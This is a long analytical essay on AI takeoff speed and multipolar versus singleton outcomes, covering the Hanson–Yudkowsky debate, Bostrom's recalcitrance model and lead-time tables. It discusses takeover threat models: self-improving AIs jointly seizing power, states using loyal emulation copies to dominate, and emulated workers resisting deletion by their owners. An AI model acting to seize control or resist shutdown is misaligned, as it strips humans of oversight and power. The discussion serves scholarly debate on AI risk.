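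One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the rest get $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too, until the profits are gone. No farmer wanted this result, but none can prevent it alone.

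Alexander listed several things that have kept the world from being like this everywhere. Resources are sometimes plentiful, people have physical limits, satisfying customers is often profitable, and people can coordinate. He feared that technology would weaken most of these. For example, employers have to let human workers sleep, but digital workers may not need to. His solution was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", which amounts to a benevolent singleton.

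Problems like the lake's are often easier to solve than that example suggests. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation for generations without a ruler to manage them. In one Swiss village, a family could send only as many cows to the common pasture as it could feed through the winter. But these were fairly small groups whose members could watch one another, and it is much harder to monitor a rival's encrypted programs on another continent.

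In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence step by step even if no AI ever tries to seize power. This current form of the worry does not require emulations or a population explosion. Governments have reasons to look after people because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do because they need workers and customers. Those reasons weaken as AI replaces people in one role after another. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, since a company or state that refuses could fall behind.

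Bostrom thought humans could live on capital or public payments after their wages disappeared, but this argument casts doubt on that. If states protect property and pay pensions partly because they depend on the public, both might become less secure just when people need them most. On the other hand, millions of retired people already live on savings and pensions without doing any work for the state, and most governments have not abandoned them.

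### Hanson's defence of a crowded future

In 2009, Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias to imagine having to move to another country. He wrote that they would look for a place with good laws, where they need not fear robbery, and would care much less about whether the inhabitants shared their values. He wanted people to think about future robots in the same way. He also considered retired people. Workers could rob them, but doing so would damage the laws that protect workers from one another. If AIs need contracts and property to deal with other AIs, they have a similar reason to leave human property alone.

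This is a strength of a multipolar world, because a singleton does not need anyone else's law. It also has a good deal of historical support, since firms compete fiercely and very few of them use armed force. But law has protected some people much better than others. European settlers in North America and Australia enforced property rights strictly among themselves while taking land from the existing inhabitants. AIs that kept their contracts with one another might likewise take property from humans, particularly if they could easily tell human owners from AI owners.

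Hanson also denied that the digital workers' lives would be bad. Most people who have ever lived were poor, and he did not think they lived like slaves. An emulation might have to work long hours to pay for its computer, but it would never have to be hungry, cold, ill or in pain. Its surroundings would look luxurious to us, because a virtual palace costs little more than a virtual shed. Someone replied that emulations who cared about palaces would lose their jobs to those who thought only about work. Hanson answered that the surroundings could be luxurious without being distracting.

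Hanson and Bostrom disagreed about how much freedom would be worth to an emulated worker. Bostrom argued that it would make little difference whether emulations were free or enslaved, since neither would have any money left after paying for necessities. Even if the law raised their wages, he argued, investors could create workers who wanted to give the extra money back. Hanson called this fanciful and said nobody would bother to select for generosity in workers who had almost nothing to give. Hanson seems right that freedom is worth something even without money, because a free worker can leave a cruel employer. But it is worth much less if a worker who leaves cannot pay for the hardware it runs on.

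Hanson also makes a more general point about how people judge their descendants. Foragers criticised the way farmers lived, farmers criticised industrial society, and people today may be just as horrified by an emulation economy. He compares them to parents thinking of disowning a child. He does not say they would be wrong, but asks them first to learn what the inhabitants of that economy enjoy and take pride in, and what they would dislike about our world. He adds that such an economy could contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living, and could be much better at preventing the extinction of civilisation.

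### Two views of the same future

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In the 2008 exchange, he said he found a future without a singleton abhorrent because so much of it would go to waste. If many agents could attack one another, they would devote enormous resources to defence and deterrence. If nobody could divide up the universe peacefully, its inhabitants would turn into "rapacious hardscrapple frontier replicators". He wanted a future full of happy, safe people having complicated kinds of fun, but thought that without a singleton, most of the available matter and energy would be used up in fights over those resources.

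One reader remarked that a tropical rainforest is highly competitive and yet looks peaceful. The reply was that bark protects trees from insects, and that trees have trunks because they compete with their neighbours for sunlight. Competition can therefore waste a lot of resources even when nobody is attacking anyone. The forest would get the same amount of light if all its trees stayed short.

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Hanson had almost opposite feelings about singletons, but doubted that their underlying values were so different. He asked whether Hanson had a "line of retreat", a plan for what to do if he turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky's was the constitutional order of uploaded minds. Hanson replied that he hadn't been setting out a moral position, and granted that people might want a singleton of their own choosing. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted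 Yudkowsky's assumptions.

Another commenter thought Hanson and Yudkowsky did disagree morally, with Hanson caring more about the total value of people's lives and Yudkowsky more about the average. A world of a billion people whose lives are worth 100 units each has a much higher average than a world of a trillion people whose lives are worth 1 unit each, but only a tenth of the total. If the commenter was right, Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about the emulation economy and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

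That would explain their dispute over low wages, but not the whole argument. A race that burns up half the galaxy leaves fewer resources for lives of any kind, and a disaster that kills everyone is bad for both the average and the total. Hanson himself had written the paper about the race. The two men disagreed less about these dangers than about wages or about whether trying to create a singleton would be even more dangerous.

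### From many powers to one

A multipolar outcome might also be temporary. Bostrom describes two ways it could turn into a singleton after the first superintelligent AIs appear.

One risk in a multipolar outcome is that one power conquers the others after a second technological breakthrough. For example, the first powerful digital minds might be emulations, which might then invent a much better kind of AI. If two powers are three days apart and do research 1,000 times faster than humans, the leader's advantage is worth about eight years of human research, which might be enough to defeat its rival. However, the advantage disappears if spies and imitators also work 1,000 times faster. Deterrence might also be weaker than it is today, because a power made up of digital minds could lose nine-tenths of its population in a counterattack and restore them from backups.

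Digital minds could also make it easier to run very large organisations. Carl Shulman suggested that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their clan. Office politics and disloyalty make human organisations less efficient as they grow. A state staffed by copies of one carefully tested, loyal official would have much less of either. The state could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

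The other way is by treaty. All the powers might gain from one, but each would need to know that the others were complying. Reliable lie detectors would help, but a leader might evade them by ordering a secret weapons programme and then having the memory of the order erased. The other powers might also detect a violation only after the cheat had become too strong to punish. To deal with this, the parties could jointly design an agency powerful enough to enforce the treaty against any of them, which would in effect be a singleton.

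The AIs would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. One AI might be able to commit itself, verifiably, to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99%. The others would then have to accept 1% or get nothing, unless they had already committed themselves to refusing unfair offers. Two AIs with incompatible commitments might end up at war. Bostrom hopes that a shared idea of fairness would prevent this. He sees no clear reason why an agreement, if one is possible, should take long.

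He may be too quick to assume that a treaty has to solve every problem. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without creating an agency that could overrule them both. Powerful AIs might likewise agree on the few matters that could destroy them and keep competing over the rest. This could prevent the worst disasters while leaving several powers in place, though it would not protect digital workers from low wages.

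A multipolar period could matter a great deal even if a singleton followed it. A treaty among a hundred powers would have to satisfy more people than a settlement imposed by one winner, provided those people still controlled the powers that negotiated it.

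## Local or distributed takeoff: the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In their 2008 exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both wanted some people to work on making it safe. By Hanson's account, they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

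They arrived at these figures by different methods. Hanson used economists' concepts for explaining past growth, because many researchers had tested them against data for decades. Yudkowsky thought that a past trend stops being a guide once its causes change. Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, held while human engineers designed the chips. He saw no reason for progress to keep the same pace if the engineers were minds running a million times faster than a human brain. Hanson granted that past growth was an uncertain guide, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern he saw in it would not continue.

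### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky developed his case over several weeks of posts. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Intelligence is the source of technological improvement.
2. An AI could rewrite its own intelligence, which people cannot do.
3. The returns on rewriting it stay high until the AI is far above the human level.
4. A few deep insights into how thinking works matter more than a great many small ones.
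5. The improvements an AI makes to itself mostly stay inside the project that built it.

Yudkowsky concluded that one project could pass all the others within weeks or hours. If improvements spread freely between projects, the rest of his argument would support only a fast takeoff, which many projects might go through together.

People have invented writing, science and computers with brains that have hardly changed since before farming. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not start thinking in accordance with it, but an AI that discovered such a rule might. Yudkowsky imagined programmers asking an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory used the old method, it could install the new one in itself and use its better memory on the next problem.

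He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest receives $300 over thirty years, while someone who reinvests it at the same rate gains more than $1,600. Reinvestment turns linear growth (dy/dt = m) into exponential growth (dy/dt = my), in which the rate is proportional to the amount already accumulated.

Yudkowsky expected a real AI to progress in jumps, which he did not think an equation like this could describe. He expected one of two results. The improvements might run out, as they do when a compiler that speeds up other programs is run on its own code and gets a single boost of perhaps 50%. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify some of its own rules of thumb, but it also soon ran out of useful changes. Otherwise, each improvement would help the AI make more, and it would foom. A gentle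 takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

The middle ground is wider than that, because many laws of diminishing returns produce growth that never stops but takes longer to double each time. For example, if the growth rate equals the square root of what has accumulated, so that dy/dt = √y, then y = t²/4. After 10 units of time y is 25, and after 20 it is 100. Whether such growth would seem gentle to observers depends on the length of a unit of time, which could be short for a machine.

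Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that returns stay high. The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he knew of no sign that it had needed a thousand times as many genes. So evolution, which searches blindly, does not seem to have met steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. There is also no direct evidence about returns above the human level, though Yudkowsky reasonably asked why the easy gains should end just there.

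An AI could also grow by getting more hardware. Yudkowsky estimated that our ancestors' brains grew fivefold in about five million years. An AI that rented computers over the internet, or broke into poorly defended ones, might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He did not think this would help a stupid program, but it could be enough to set off a chain reaction in one that was already improving slowly.

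Yudkowsky thought the largest jump would come from insight. Someone who learns calculus can solve many physics problems that would otherwise need separate tricks. Yudkowsky expected a similar jump once an AI could do AI theory and rewrite the standard textbook on artificial intelligence as well as its own code.

Yudkowsky thought the gains would stay in one place because AI programs in 2008 shared almost nothing they had learned. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but not another program's understanding of chess. Even two copies of the same program that each formed their own concept of an apple would, in effect, have stored their thoughts in different languages. It would be harder still for programs with different designs to exchange ideas, let alone improvements to their code.

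### The precedent of human brains

In his post "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagined two observers discussing the first humans, after watching life evolve without ever seeing intelligence. One predicts that humans will eventually design complex machines in a matter of centuries, whereas evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce anything comparable. The other finds this absurd, because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years and humans have made only hand axes. This observer also argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA with humans, so they should be about 95% as good at having ideas, and humans should profit from trading ideas with them.

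The sceptic was wrong, and Hanson did not dispute that humans had left the chimpanzees far behind. He attributed this to the difficulty of passing useful genes from one species to another, which meant chimpanzees could not acquire what had made human brains better. Among humans, inventions spread by imitation as well as by conquest, and this has limited how far the first group to have an invention can get ahead. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the other AIs.

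Yudkowsky answered that a person could not install an improved brain algorithm or faster neurons. This is true, but it concerns the gap between AIs and people, not between one AI and another. Many AIs could keep pace with each other while all of them outpaced humans, and Yudkowsky thought they might then bargain with each other and take over together. The precedent of human brains is therefore a reason to worry even about a distributed takeoff, but it gives less reason to expect a single winner, unless AIs turn out to be as bad at copying one another as chimpanzees were at copying humans.

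### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the debate by asking readers to imagine they were investors. A company called UberTool wants money to develop a set of tools that each help improve the others. It might sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself. Once its costs are low enough, it will suddenly enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve tools, but he counted at most three periods in human history when this had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

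Hanson knew of no one who had come closer to UberTool's plan than Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. He gathered a skilled team, and in 1968 they demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The team had a long head start on one of the century's most powerful technologies and spent years using their tools to improve their tools, though Engelbart never suggested that they would take over the world.

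Engelbart's team did not get far ahead of anyone. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson did not think the team had missed a key idea, and he doubted that seeing the computers of 2008 would have helped them much. He argued that most tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If UberTool would fail for that reason, he asked, why would a small team with an AI do any better?

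Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the thinking, which was the most important part of the work. A word processor might make an author 20% faster at producing pages but only 2% better at having ideas, and better computers depend on better ideas. The team also relied on the rest of the world for nearly everything. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. An AI could escape both limits by doing the thinking itself and taking over more and more of the work that outsiders had been doing.

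Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, but it does show that good tools and an early start are not enough for a small group to get ahead of the rest of the world while people still do most of the thinking. A tool that does research would be a better test of Yudkowsky's argument.

### Details, knowledge and trade

Hanson returned to the importance of small improvements in 2010, in a post about cities. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city is organised and who can meet whom there. Although a brilliant theory of cities might in principle let somebody build a far better one on empty land and make trillions, nobody expects this, because a city works well only if its builders get a great many details right. Hanson thought minds were similar, with many parts that depend on one another in intricate ways, and that nobody would know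 enough to redesign them all at once.

He also thought that an AI's knowledge might matter more than its architecture, the basic design by which it learns and reasons. Lenat had concluded this from his experience with Eurisko, and went on to start Cyc, a project in which people spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. If machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little, a clever new design will not suddenly make one brilliant, because somebody still has to supply the knowledge.

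Yudkowsky was scathing about Cyc. He suggested replacing all the English words in an AI's memory with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc, he said, would have almost nothing left, because its words had never been connected to the things they referred to. A trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up cards saying that Paris is the capital of France, but the chimpanzee would not know anything about France.

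Hanson's 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" gives another reason to doubt that one group could get far ahead on its own. He wrote that futurists like to imagine self-sufficient space colonies and factories that can make anything, although almost everything people use today depends on work done all over the world. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build under the sea than in space, but hardly anyone wants to build one there. He suspected that people still pictured their future homes as something like the small tribes of their ancestors. To get far ahead on its own, a group would need a field that could advance without progress in other fields, and advances in that field would have to be enough to take over the world.

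Yudkowsky pointed out that computers do most of their work on their own general-purpose processors rather than sending each task to a distant specialist machine. Hanson replied a few days later that computing was becoming less local. Events since then have favoured his view, as much of the world's computing has moved into large data centres. AI companies also depend on a few chip manufacturers and on large amounts of outside electricity. However, a laboratory can buy its chips from the same factory as its rivals without sharing its discoveries with them.

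### Earlier jumps in growth

Hanson did expect a dramatic change. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, he identified four times when a faster kind of growth began with little warning: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. According to his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, the latest jump made growth 60 times as fast. World output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and now doubles about every 15 years.

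If the pattern continued, another transition would take a few years at most, and output would then double every week to month. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single project would control such a boom.

Hanson thought the historical record suggested otherwise, at least since the beginning of farming. The first living things left no trace of any rival form of life, and humans got far ahead of other animals, but early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. Although he listed many things that affect how unequal success is, Hanson attributed the difference mainly to how easily information leaked. A farmer can watch what a neighbour plants, and a manufacturer can copy a machine or hire someone who has worked with it. He allowed that a country that led the next transition might dominate the world about as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

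The gains spread widely in only two transitions, which is a small sample, and even then they did not reach everybody. Ancient DNA shows that in much of Europe, farmers largely replaced the earlier hunter-gatherers, who could in principle have learned to farm. Leaks help those who have the ability and time to use them. Yudkowsky also objected that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category assumes much of what Hanson wanted to show. An AI that can change its own way of thinking may be as different from a steam engine as the first living cell was from a rock.

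### A shared boom in emulations

Hanson thought that emulations would probably come before hand-coded AI. He expected that nobody would pay for a project with a 1% chance of success while it cost a trillion dollars. Once the cost fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. When one of them finally produced a sane and cooperative emulation, investors would put large sums into its competitors. Hanson thought there could not be very many ways to emulate a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

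Hanson thought the first brain emulation might well be too expensive to be useful. Projects would look for ways to simplify it without driving it mad, and would find a few large savings followed by many small ones. The first group to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations, or the first to make them cheap. Regulators might take months or years to approve them, and businesses would need time to reorganise. The winners could make trillions of dollars, but secrets would leak throughout. Without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, Hanson did not see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

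Carl Shulman thought this overlooked what the leading project could do with its own product. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, a project that had a few thousand engineers can run millions of copies of the best ones if it has enough computers. Shulman wrote *s* for the amount of research done, *h* for the amount of hardware, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate ds/dt = h × e, and *e* rises as *s* does.

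More hardware therefore makes every software improvement more valuable. If each unit of hardware runs ten researchers, a project with 1,000 units has 10,000 researchers, and doubling the software's efficiency adds another 10,000. With a million units, the same improvement adds ten million. A project making steady progress on a little hardware could set off an explosion by getting much more, either from a government or with money earned by selling its emulations' work.

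Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. If other firms would pay $500 a day to rent an emulated engineer, a project that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up that $500, so the research is no cheaper than for anyone else. This is correct for a small firm in a competitive market. But if only one firm knew how to make cheap emulations, it would have to lower its price to rent out millions more, so it would give up less than $500 a day for each additional one it kept. Governments might not care about the lost income.

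Shulman expected governments to take over. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A state could staff the project with loyal copies, like those in his superorganisms, and regularly replace them with saved versions to keep their values from drifting. Some copies would control military robots and watch the population, while others did research at thousands of times human speed. The state might soon be able to disarm everyone else and become a singleton.

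Hanson found this far-fetched and told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He doubted that copies would cooperate well enough to hold a strong cartel together, since twins quarrel and groups of ideologues split into factions. He also expected that learning to change human nature would take time, and that companies looking for profit would choose people to scan for their sanity and skills, not for extreme loyalty.

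In reply, Shulman described what would happen to emulations who fell behind. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer called Alice work on one of Google's server farms. A new programming language comes into use, and copies of Bob, who knows it, will do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for the hardware they run on, so Google is about to delete them. If they accept this peacefully, emulations must be very easy to control, and a state could use equally obedient ones to take over the world. If they resist, the human owners of the server farm may lose their property. Either possibility threatens the peaceful transition Hanson described.

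Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) suggests that emulations could retire to a much slower speed at very little cost. The Alices would then have less reason to fight, because losing their jobs would not mean dying. That would make mass resistance less likely but would not stop a state from choosing loyal people to copy. Shulman's route to dominance also does not require a foom, only a lead and a reliable way of keeping copies loyal. Hanson therefore has a harder time dismissing it than Yudkowsky's scenario, since his own account includes a leader who might be a year ahead.

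### Hours or years

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position in a post called "Stuck In Throat" on 30 November 2008. He agreed with Yudkowsky that if an AI could take over the world without warning, and nobody could stop other people from building one, the only reasonable plan was to try to build a safe one first. The claim he found hardest to accept was that an AI would improve so rapidly, perhaps doubling its abilities in an hour.

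This mattered because an hour is much shorter than the lead time between projects or the time people need to react. Suppose the second-best project is six months behind and a government needs a month to respond to an emergency. If takeoff lasts five years, the second project will be well into its own takeoff before the first has finished, and the government will have many chances to step in. If takeoff lasts a week, neither can act in time. Hanson accepted that a better architecture could make an AI grow faster, but he doubted that people would soon find one that made this much difference.

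He had other doubts. A single measure of how smart an AI is might not capture its many different abilities. Its creators might be able to slow it down as it approached human level and examine its goals. If fast emulations already existed, they might be able to keep up with it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a New York trading firm. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Beforehand, 45 members of the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson did not make much of this, since people with unusual views tend to gain votes in such debates. He wrote that the main issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would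 be. If a few of them were enormous, one team might find the first and use it to find the rest before anyone else could. He thought many insights of modest size were more likely, as in other fields.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did not change Hanson's mind. In a July 2014 post, "I Still Don't Get Foom", he defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Human brains do these tasks by combining many specialised parts, and computers do them by combining software that people have built up over decades. Hanson could imagine machines becoming better than people at almost everything in this way, but he did not see how one small project with a tiny share of the world's resources could become better at improving software than the rest of the world combined, which was already trying as hard as it could.

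This fair question puts the burden of proof on those who expect a local takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that the rest of the world would be using human brains. His answer holds only if one project is well ahead of the others in getting an AI that can do the research. If several projects get one at about the same time, the leader again competes with rivals who have much the same advantages.

The answer also affects how much anyone can usefully do in advance. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) observed that people have usually waited for concrete examples of powerful things before working out how to control them. In the year 1000, nobody could have thought very usefully about how to control cars or international courts. Waiting is much safer if AI's abilities grow over years in many places than if the first clear example takes over the world within a week.

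### The predictions so far

In 2023, the LessWrong contributor 1a3orn reviewed both men's predictions from the debate and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. The result depends on which predictions are given the most weight, because each man was clearly wrong about some important things.

Hanson was wrong to expect brain emulations first. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Meanwhile, AI that does not copy any particular brain has become good at writing, programming and mathematics.

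On Cyc, Yudkowsky was right that entering facts by hand would not produce a capable AI. But Hanson's broader suggestion, that knowledge would matter more than architecture, has held up rather well. Most leading language models use versions of the same architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Much of these models' ability comes from the enormous amount of human writing that companies train them on. Learning from that writing has worked far better than Yudkowsky's remarks about Cyc would suggest.

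Yudkowsky had a better idea than Hanson of how general such systems would be. He thought it would be hard to build an AI that could do a job such as biological research as well as a person but could do nothing else, just as it would be hard to build an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. Today's language models can translate, write programs and answer questions about biology. He took Hanson to be describing a large population of specialists that could do everything a person can, but only together, and that picture looks less accurate.

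Yudkowsky's predictions about sharing were less accurate. A developer can now download a trained model and adapt it to a new purpose, or use one model's answers to train another. This is much closer to trading what AIs have learned than anything that existed in 2008. Sharing has become easier partly because so many companies use similar architectures, which he had not expected.

The most revealing test is a scenario from Yudkowsky's list of ways AI might develop. In it, programmers who only partly understood intelligence would build a system that was good at many tasks but could not redesign itself, and would improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to the abilities of an average person. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against his position to some degree. The scenario reasonably describes what happened with language models over the following fifteen years. Researchers improved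 them mainly through more data, more computing power and many changes to training, and the models did not rewrite themselves.

In 2017, Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from only the rules by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky argued that this supported his side of the debate, because a fairly simple design had quickly surpassed the best human players without improving its own code. Hanson replied that it was a specialised program for one game. AlphaGo Zero also did not stay ahead for long, because within about seven months Facebook had released an open-source program that used the same methods and could beat top professionals.

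In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was smarter than he had thought this technology would get. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, had scaled further than he had expected. This progress makes it easier to believe that AI could pass the human level quickly, but it also weakens his argument that progress depends on deep insights, because companies got so far by applying known methods on a much larger scale.

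### How close the leaders are

If a few secret insights could put one project far ahead of the rest, we should see some sign of it in the gaps between laboratories. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors took about a year to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and described how it was trained.

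By late 2026, no laboratory had moved far ahead of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared the lead in publicly available models, and Chinese companies that release their models openly were some months behind. Laboratories often use new models internally before releasing them, so a comparison of public models could miss a recent lead, but a large lead held for years would have been hard to hide.

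This is good evidence against the idea that AI discoveries stay inside the project that makes them, at least while people do most of the research. Employees change jobs, companies publish papers, and rivals can learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. It is also some evidence against the idea that a few deep insights are decisive, but the two ideas are hard to separate, because even a very deep insight gives nobody a lasting lead if everyone else has it within four months.

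The evidence is a much weaker guide to an AI that improves itself. For most of this period, human researchers designed the models and decided what to try next, so the laboratories' record cannot show whether returns would stay high once AI did that work. AI's share of it has begun to grow only recently. Today's gaps also do not show that leaks would keep up with much faster research, because even a four-month lead could then equal many years of human work.

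## How takeoff speed turns a lead into dominance

A four-month lead matters more when progress is faster. Bostrom tried to work out how much more in two chapters of *Superintelligence*. In the first, he considered how quickly an AI would improve once it reached human level, and in the second, whether the project that built it could then dominate everyone else.

For Bostrom, takeoff starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has today's information sources and tools, and ends when it is far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff would leave time to train experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff, people could use existing institutions but could not build new ones, and a government might keep the takeoff secret. In a fast takeoff, people could do nothing more complicated than open the briefcase that a president uses to order a nuclear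 strike.

### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom's model of takeoff is a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose 100 engineers can raise an AI's score on some test by 10 points a month. If recalcitrance stays the same, 200 equally good engineers can raise it by 20 points a month. If the next points are twice as hard to get, the 200 engineers can raise it by only 10 points a month. Bostrom warned that the equation is only qualitative until someone decides how to measure intelligence and effort. But it shows that a fast takeoff could come from either low recalcitrance or very rapid growth in effort.

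Recalcitrance usually rises as people use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. A jigsaw puzzle gets harder after the edges are done, then easier again for the last few pieces. Bostrom thought AI might get easier to improve at around the human level. A single missing insight could delay human-level AI for years while the other parts improved, so that the AI jumped far past people once somebody found it. An AI's general reasoning could also improve for a long time without affecting its answers, because its specialised tricks still worked better, until the general reasoning suddenly overtook them.

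An AI could also improve without better algorithms. Bostrom imagined one that read with only a ten-year-old's comprehension but could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project could also spend a million dollars to give a program that ran on one PC thousands of times as much hardware, though expanding a program that already needed a supercomputer would cost much more.

Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book, thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), she asked how an AI that could read extremely fast could reach human level without already having read most of the internet. She argued similarly that if cheap hardware would help, the project should have bought it earlier.

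She was right about the reading, since companies trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far below human level at most tasks. The point about hardware is less clear, because training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that had just trained a human-level AI could probably run many copies on the same chips.

### The crossover

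The effort to improve an AI comes from the people in the project, the rest of the world, and the AI itself. At first the AI contributes very little. Bostrom expected the human effort to grow as the AI began to look promising, since investors would put in more money and researchers would work harder. At some point the AI might contribute more to its own improvement than the project and the outside world combined, which he called the crossover. If the project's staff do the work of 1,000 researchers and useful outside work amounts to another 4,000, the AI reaches the crossover when it does the work of more than 5,000.

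An ordinary product is far from this point, as Yudkowsky had said of Engelbart's tools. Grace gave the example of Google, where if employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, a 10% faster search engine saves only 0.05% of their working time. To get strong feedback, Google would have to supply most of what its employees need to think and work.

Grace also doubted that more interest would speed up progress as much as Bostrom supposed. She looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little connection between the funding and several measures of progress. She wrote out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and thought the most controversial was that progress would either become explosive before the crossover or reach the crossover soon after human level.

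After the crossover, each improvement makes the AI better at designing the next. With constant recalcitrance, this gives exponential growth. Bostrom also worked through a case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the AI's intelligence, I. Before the crossover, people supply a roughly constant effort, c, so dI/dt = cI, and he assumed that this doubles the AI's intelligence every 18 months. After the crossover, the AI adds its own effort, so dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was then.

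The equation gives an infinite result at 18 months, so physical limits would have to slow the AI down before then. Bostrom meant the example only as an illustration. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, but that a slow one was still possible.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Other writers use milder terms. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". That could mean much less, since a country might be able to win any likely war but not to conquer everyone else.

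Whether the leading project gets such an advantage depends partly on how its lead time compares with the length of takeoff. Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to see what lead times are typical.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
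| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If they are a good guide, one project would go through a fast takeoff alone, several would go through a slow one together, and a moderate takeoff could produce either result.

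The figures are rough because they depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union was three years behind on the fusion bomb only if its 1953 test, which got most of its power from fission, does not count. The first American in space went up a month after Yuri Gagarin but did not orbit, and the first American to orbit went up ten months after Gagarin. Six races between two governments are also a small sample. But the gaps between leading AI companies since 2023, from about four months to a year, are in the same range.

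### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose capability doubles every D months and the second project is L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2<sup>L/D</sup>. With a six-month lead:

- If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival.
- If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.
- If it doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable.

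A gap that hardly matters in ordinary times could become enormous during a takeoff, even though the lead is the same length. This is the simplest form of the argument that speed leads to dominance, and it oversimplifies in at least three ways.

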